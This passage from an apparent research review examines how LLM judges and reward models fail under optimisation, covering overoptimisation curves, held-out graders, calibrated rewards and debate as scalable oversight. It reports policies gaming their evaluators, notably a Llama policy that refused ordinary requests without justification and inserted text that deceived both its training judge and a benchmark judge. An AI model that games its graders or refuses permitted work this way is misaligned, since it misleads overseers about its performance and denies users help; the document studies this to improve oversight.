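| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B judge that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge as the reward produced the worst of the five policies, and training with the least accurate produced the second best. All five policies ended well above their starting score of 0.232.

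Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more answers a reward near the end of the scale, which left GRPO with little variation within each group. That can't be the whole explanation if they used standard GRPO, which makes up for small differences in reward by dividing by the spread within the group. Bunched rewards would do harm if the remaining differences were mostly noise, because GRPO would magnify the noise.

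The explanation may simply be that the probes were fitted on different amounts of data. The accuracy figures come from probes fitted on about 2,400 answers, but the researchers fitted the 1.7B probe that supplied rewards separately, on 500. If they did the same for the other sizes, the small sample may have hurt the larger models' probes more, because larger models have more activations to fit. The reward probes might then rank differently from the probes in the accuracy test. Testing each reward probe on answers from the policy it trained would help settle this.

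### Errors that help training

Researchers have known for some time that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict the quality of the policy it trains. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues on this "proxy gap". Razin and colleagues (2025) supplied part of a theory by showing, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, that training slows down when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards, however well it ranks them. A reward model that scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51 is as accurate as one that scores them 0 and 1, but it gives a far weaker signal unless the rewards are rescaled, as they are in GRPO.

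Shang and colleagues go further and argue that some errors speed training up. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt. Each answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. If the answers have nothing in common, the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward.

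Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.372, which is 26 times as fast. Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best answer is so rare that its logit barely moves.

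Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average reward drops to −0.98, the best answer's logit grows at 0.020, and the mediocre answer's falls slightly, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. An accuracy test would still count the mistake against the reward model.

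Other errors make little difference either way. If the policy hardly ever writes an answer, its reward scarcely affects training, and an answer that scores below the policy's average will usually become less likely whatever its exact score. Shang and colleagues turned this idea into a modified measure of accuracy. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, a reward model passes if

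$$r(x,y^-) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Ranking the pair wrongly doesn't count as an error if the rejected answer still scores below that average. The same reward model can therefore score differently for different policies.

To test the measure, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, using RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. They used another reward model as the ground truth. The modified measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version correlated above 0.4 with those gains, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, was "markedly less predictive" than accuracy on examples from the training data.

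Thirteen reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured value of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Still, the researchers chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, which should have made a strong relationship easy to see. They also found similar results with another dataset and another stand-in for the truth. A developer probably couldn't choose well among such reward models by benchmark accuracy alone.

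The theory also bears on how finely a judge should score. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half marks for following one could lead it to learn only the easier instruction, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both. Zhang and colleagues' ratings also gave partial credit, but they mostly helped. The results are compatible if partial credit helps policies that would otherwise get no signal and holds back policies that can earn it without learning the whole task. Either way, the better reward depends on what the policy can already do, which static accuracy doesn't measure.

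### Why training may tolerate bad rewards

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that cheap, error-prone judges can be good enough to train with. They used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with rewards from up to 12 LLM judges, which they call verifiers. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, provided the reference labels and graded the trained Qwen3 models.

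Many of the cheap judges did well. On the mixed medical test, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 0.45, almost the same as the 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference labels better than Grok did, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.37. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B at the recorded prices, although Claude also used a more thorough procedure.

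The judge that is right 60% of the time helps explain how this is possible. In a GRPO group of two, the better answer gets an advantage of +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. This average signal is weak but favors the better answer, and training adds up many thousands of such signals. A policy that learns a general habit, such as explaining its reasoning, can average out the judge's mistakes as a leaderboard does, whereas best-of-n selection can't because each choice is final. So poor recovery in best-of-n selection doesn't show that a judge would be a poor reward.

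This works only if the mistakes are independent of anything the policy can learn. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, and each time because it prefers the longer answer, its mistakes push the policy toward longer answers and more training makes the policy worse. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects. On the hard medical tasks, Plesner and colleagues measured an F1 of about 0.76 for both Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B. Gemma was one of the best judges for training. Qwen3 8B graded a policy that had started as a copy of itself, and that policy ended up worse than before training. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps the judge shared the policy's blind spots, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

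Very weak judges could also make a policy worse. Training with LFM2 24B as the judge, which had an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical tasks, left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting point, although an 8-billion-parameter policy still improved. The paper's subtitle describes post-training as robust to erroneous rewards, which is a stronger claim than these results support, and Plesner and colleagues say that the judges are not interchangeable.

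The researchers compared ways to choose a judge, one of which relies on static accuracy. It takes the cheapest judge with an accuracy of at least 80%, or the cheapest overall if none qualifies. On average this kept 82% of the improvement that the best judge achieved, but on the mixed medical test it kept only 46%. Using Gemma 4 26B throughout kept 95%, but the researchers picked that judge after seeing how well it trained policies. A developer without those results would have had only the accuracy figures. The accuracy figures came from 20 hard tasks, plus 20 easier ones for the mixed test, so small differences between judges may have been due to chance.

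Tolerance for errors can explain why accuracy is a weak predictor of policy quality. If most decent judges train policies of similar quality, differences in their accuracy predict little, and accuracy is useful mainly for ruling out bad judges. Plesner and colleagues report that the strength of the relationship between accuracy and policy quality depends on which training runs they include. This explanation can't account for Shang and colleagues' results, however, because their reward models varied widely in accuracy.

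### Benchmarks that try to predict training

Another possibility is that accuracy predicts training results well enough when the test resembles the training. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark of 2,830 questions with this in mind. Each question comes with information about what a particular user wants and two good answers from the same model, one written to meet the user's needs and one written not to. People rated both kinds of answer above 4 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the second kind only about 1.5 for meeting the user's needs. A reward model can therefore rely less on obvious differences in quality to choose between them. The best reward model reached about 76% accuracy in its strongest category.

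Ma and colleagues then used reward models for best-of-n selection and for training with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. They report that accuracy on their benchmark correlated much better with the results than accuracy on earlier benchmarks for personalised reward models did. This is partly because they graded the resulting answers on the same kind of user-specific criteria that they had used to build the benchmark, so a reward model that recognised those criteria was likely to do well on both. Still, a useful benchmark should work this way, and it is encouraging that accuracy predicts results better when the test measures what the developer wants from the policy.

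Landesberg's experiment shows the opposite approach failing. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, without making the judge any better at separating similar answers. A benchmark full of easy pairs would similarly overstate a judge's usefulness to a developer whose policy rarely produces terrible answers.

### What would reconcile the results

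Most of these findings fit together if a reward's usefulness depends on how well it orders the answers that a particular policy writes, and on whether its mistakes cancel out. A rough measure of accuracy would then be enough to reject very poor judges, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, but would not help much in choosing among decent ones. Shang and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain this way, because accuracy remained a weak guide even on examples from the training data. They suspect that rankings carry too little information, since a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much.

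Researchers could test this directly by taking one good judge and making three worse versions, all equal in static accuracy: one with random mistakes, one whose mistakes always favour longer answers, and one whose scores are so coarse that many answers tie. They could then train several copies of the same policy with each version and have people grade the results. If the policies turned out much alike, static accuracy would be the right thing to measure. Plesner and colleagues note that earlier work introduced artificial errors into rewards for tasks with checkable answers. Doing the same for open-ended tasks, with different kinds of error at equal accuracy, would show which kinds matter.

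If the kind of error does matter, a fixed set of labelled answers will not be enough to test a reward model. Researchers would have to sample answers from the policy they intend to train, as Shang and colleagues' modified measure already requires, and repeat the test as the policy changes. They could still use the same models, labels and statistics as people who study leaderboard judges, but a reward model's score would mean little unless they also named the policy it was meant to train.

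## Whether judges and reward models fail in the same way under optimisation

A policy in training can exploit an evaluator's mistakes only if those mistakes follow a pattern, such as overrating long answers. If LLM judges and scalar reward models overrate the same kinds of answer, research on one should apply to the other, but a judge would be a poor check on a policy trained with a reward model.

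### Biases on fixed answers

Reward models and LLM judges both tend to favour long answers. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work on this bias by Singhal and colleagues for reward models and by Saito and colleagues for LLM judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions using scores from each of five judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of answers reaching a 4,000-character cap rose from about 4% before training to 97% after it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average answer grew from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. A length penalty during training kept the average to 1,815 characters, and the model scored slightly higher, at 0.314 instead of 0.296, so most of the extra text had apparently added nothing.

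Responses can also grow longer for reasons other than bias. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Its average solution still grew from 837 to 1,049 tokens, presumably because it learned to work through problems more fully.

Scalar reward models that score each answer separately avoid position bias, but a judge may have it even when it sees only one answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked a 27-billion-parameter model whether an answer was correct or incorrect, and averaged its verdicts over both orders of the two options. Without the averaging, its accuracy on one benchmark was 5.4 points lower.

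A judge's scores for single answers can also conflict with its pairwise verdicts on the same answers. This can't happen with a Bradley–Terry model, which compares answers by the difference between their scores. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in 23% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B, partly because a five-point scale often gives unequal answers the same score. Taking the expected score on a finer scale reduced the figure to 15%.

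Style also affects judges' verdicts. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, can correct for features such as length and formatting. One policy that Liu and colleagues trained won more than 95% of its comparisons without the correction and between 86% and 91% with it. A scalar reward model could learn to favour style in a similar way, because the people or models that labelled its training data may have preferred a particular style.

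There is less evidence on self-preference. In Anthropic's pilot study of its auditing tool, some judges seemed to favour their own model family slightly. A scalar reward model writes no answers of its own to favour, but it might still favour text from the language model it was built on. Of the four biases, length has the best evidence in both judges and reward models, while position bias is a clear difference between the two.

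### The overoptimisation curve

These biases exist before anyone trains on the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. They needed far more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which they used to train scalar reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection.

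The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score closely followed these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-n selection, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, picking the best of 8 answers raises the gold score by 0.86, and picking the best of about 1,400 raises it by 1.25, the maximum. With 60,000 answers the gain drops to 1.16, even though the chosen answer's proxy score is higher than with fewer answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula for the gold score from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted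 the results with 60,000.

The simple model of selection described earlier can't produce such a fall, because it assumes normally distributed errors. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors weren't normally distributed or something other than selection for random noise contributed to the fall.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size. If that held generally, a static test would be a decent guide to how an evaluator behaves under optimisation.

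*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies were probably exploiting more than length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let a policy move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons its reward model learned from, a question the original work left partly open.

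### A policy that deceived its judges

In March 2026 Liu and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with LLM judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using the gold judge's scores for about 164,000 answers. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps with the judges' scores as rewards. The gold judge periodically scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

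The clearest evidence that judges and scalar reward models can fail alike comes from judges that didn't reason, which failed much as Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models had. Most of the policies eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

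With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Static accuracy was a poor predictor of this difference between judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
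|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

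The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), but only the policies trained against the smaller judge kept improving. Rubrics from the gold judge raised the larger judge's agreement to 89.7, the highest in the table, but policies trained against it still hacked it. These results are very hard to explain if equal static performance means equal robustness, as Gao and colleagues tentatively suggested for scalar models.

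Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request without justification and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. They had written the gold judge's prompt to guard against adversarial outputs, and they revised it several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. The policy's high score from the gold judge, the experiment's measure of the truth, was therefore also a product of reward hacking.

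The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to deceive one of them would often deceive the gold judge too. Policies trained against judges that had learned to reason from scores alone found tricks that the gold judge rejected, which supports this explanation. The two 4-billion-parameter judges are the best comparison because they differed by less than one point in agreement.

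The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of the 982 in the main experiment. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed worse reward hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge, and on average neither set scored as high with the gold judge as the policies in the main experiment. Longer reasoning might make simple tricks fail, leaving only those that also earn high scores from the gold judge.

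### When the benchmark's judge makes the same mistakes

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses different prompts from the training set-up and compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them singly. Liu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. On difficult prompts it scored 39.1%, above the much larger Qwen3-32B. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, also through deceptive outputs.

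This benchmark's judge shared an important error with the training judge, so it wasn't an independent check. A developer who relied on the benchmark would conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with o3 at creative writing, and would have done so while following the usual advice to evaluate with a different model from the one used in training.

It's less clear how widely such errors transfer, though they seem to transfer across model families in some cases and not others. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment tested transfer between related models. The Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2 than the Llama policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks that policies learned against two judges partly fooled a Llama judge from another family, while tricks learned against a third judge hardly fooled it. The paper also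 describes work by Zhou (2026) in which a judge approved more and more of a policy's answers to school mathematics problems while the policy's accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes.

The result also affects how to read the original curve. Gao and colleagues treated their gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the gold model had flaws that people would have noticed, the proxies would have learned some of them from its labels, and the policies could have exploited them without lowering the gold score. Such a curve shows when a policy begins to exploit errors that only the proxy makes, but it may reveal the exploitation of shared errors too late or not at all.

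### Held-out graders

One response to this problem is to use several graders from different companies and keep them all out of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, with five passes over each set. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. The paper defines the exploitation rate as the share, by rubric weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

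With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Repeating the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies gave much the same result as the first run with GPT-4o-mini.

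The two judges' mistakes were strikingly similar. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Consider a criterion that asks an answer to say that bond purchases lower interest rates and to explain why:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that said rates fall but gave no reason.
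- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but less precise, such as a general discussion of interest rates.

Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. That may be right, but both judges are OpenAI models, so their shared origin could also explain the similarity. The panel can't settle this, because it reveals only the mistakes that its members don't make.

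A held-out grader may also share a bad rubric with the training judge. With the stronger judge, graders using the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but graders without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A different model applying the same rubrics would have missed these faults, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, which favoured long answers with many claims.

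Some checks depend less on a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write them with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the rubric unaided. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could therefore use it to decide roughly when to stop training, without calling the panel at every checkpoint. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a training judge to study how they set off reward hacking, so researchers know in advance at least one mistake that the policy might exploit.

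### Checking a judge against a program

Computer-use agents operate software through clicks and keystrokes, and a program can often inspect the computer afterwards to check whether the agent did its task. The program's errors probably have little in common with a language model's. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to track reward hacking during training. Its judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, turns an agent's screenshots into a written timeline and looks at individual screenshots when it needs more evidence.

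They trained agents on three groups of tasks, involving the Chrome browser, a presentation program and the operating system. Each group had 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and each run lasted 75 steps. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier judges for the same kind of task.

| Reward | Judge-approved success | Program-confirmed success | Rise the program didn't confirm |
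|---|---|---|---|
| Program | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 2.9 |

By the judges' verdicts alone, CUAJudge appeared to have trained the best agent by far. Its approval rate was 7.4 points below the program's at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. OS-Themis was stricter than the program throughout, so its agent didn't learn to exploit it much, but the agent also learned little else. On test tasks, the agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for the agent trained on the program's verdicts and 32% for the one trained with SeekJudge.

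The change in the gap is more informative than its size, because a judge can be consistently strict or lenient even if the policy hasn't exploited it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two language models, comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap between them. But the gap also won't widen if the policy exploits a mistake that both judges make, so a program is the safer check where one exists.

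Programs make mistakes too. On another set of about 1,000 attempts, Wan and colleagues found 71 cases where the program and a strong judge disagreed. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge in 48 of them. Some of SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points may therefore have been real successes that the program missed. But Wan and colleagues had fitted the last stage of their judge's scoring to the program's verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents, which probably helped the two agree. In one test without that fitting, SeekJudge still trained a better agent than the program did.

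### Calibrated and combined rewards

Another approach is to make the reward reflect uncertainty. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with a *calibrated* reward, whose value should match the probability that an answer is right. If the evaluator gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Their evaluator has an output layer, like a scalar reward model, but answers a written question about the response, like a judge. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from other models and then kept it fixed. They also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so an uncertain score has less influence on training.

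Training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, covering 25,600 answers, raised its accuracy on a 500-problem test from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9%, with the correct answers as the reward, but only 72.8% with random rewards. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

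But calibration didn't carry over to harder problems. In a 50-step run on problems the model mostly failed, the evaluator put the average chance of a correct answer at 0.28, when the true rate was 0.17. The overestimate wasn't clearly hacking, since the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. Still, it shows that a reward calibrated on one set of problems can be overconfident on another. The tests used one training run per reward, on problems with checkable answers, and the evaluator was a model from the researchers' own company.

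Combining judges might help if their mistakes differ. Liu, Harrington and colleagues first averaged the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. The policy trained on the average scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by policies trained on each judge alone. They then removed answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed, by giving each the average reward of its group so that its advantage was zero. This affected about 5% of answers but raised the policy's score to 0.347. Their best combination paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge and also removed disagreements. The policy trained with it scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

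The results seem fragile. In a smaller test, removing 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. Removing a few disputed answers seems unlikely to do so much harm, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the best combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five runs. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but the combination still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

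Disagreement between judges can reveal only mistakes they don't share. If both judges give a deceptive answer full marks, the method keeps it and trains the policy to produce more like it. An ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have approved many of the Llama policy's deceptive outputs. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases remain, and that their method may discard cases where one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed.

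The encouraging results also come from short runs. Wan and colleagues trained for 75 steps and Agnihotri and Kapoor for 100, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores began to climb quickly. Liu and colleagues' longest runs covered more than a million answers, at least 40 times as many as Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run. A short run can expose a weak judge, as CUAJudge's failure within 75 steps shows, but a judge that holds up for 100 steps may still have flaws that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit.

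## What changes when the judge is weaker than the model it judges

Better prompts, swapping the order of the answers and providing reference solutions improved GPT-4's verdicts on weaker chatbots. If the same methods work when the judge is weaker than the model it grades, scalable oversight is ordinary judge research on harder material. But a weaker judge may need something else, such as a second model to argue with the first, in which case the two areas differ in technique as well as purpose. Debate experiments are the main test of this, and their results depend heavily on what makes the judge weaker.

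### When the judge can't see the evidence

Researchers can make any judge weaker by hiding information from it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, and short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. People played the experts in both debates and consultancies, and 12 of the 19 who took part belonged to New York University's debate team.

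Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so in a consultancy, judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did. It also debated poorly, repeating its quotations and seldom engaging with its opponent's points.

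In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges who hadn't read the story chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
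|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive consultants made the LLM judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. A consultant is much like a policy rewarded for convincing a single judge, so the result suggests that adding an opponent can reverse the effect of optimisation on the judge's accuracy. However, the researchers only selected among arguments and didn't train any model to win.

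The set-up also favoured debate. The judge could be as capable as the debaters in every other way, and software confirmed that their quotations were genuine. Debate may have worked partly by letting the judge look things up.

### When the judge can see everything

A judge of code or mathematics can usually see the whole problem and the whole answer, and is weaker only because it may not understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, but by less than in the earlier work. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone. The comparison with the lone judge matters more, because a consultant who has to defend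 a wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in this setting, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles about grids of coloured squares. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared debate, in which the stronger model also played a critic who could agree or disagree, with open consultancy, which had no critic.

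| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

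On code, debate helped only one of two pairs with nearly the same gap in solving ability, so the gap doesn't explain the results. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a law.

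Two results bring this form of debate closer to ordinary judging. Rebuttals added nothing, so the judge needed only one critique. A simpler judge prompt also reduced the first pair's gain from 14 points to 7.3, because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Where debate helped, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. If accuracy were all that mattered, a developer might as well use the critic as the judge. The developer keeps the weaker judge because it is more trusted than the critic, which is a copy of the model being judged. Leaderboard researchers seldom have to decide which of their models to trust, so this is a real difference between their work and scalable oversight, but these experiments didn't test it because no critic had an incentive to mislead.

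People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

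The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, which started near 85% and had less room to improve. The human percentages would fit 53 correct answers from 92 people, which isn't clearly better than chance. Groups with weighted votes did better, at 65.3%.

Recchia and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. A judge who usually defers to a good model is hard to beat on average accuracy, even though deferring provides no oversight when the model is wrong.

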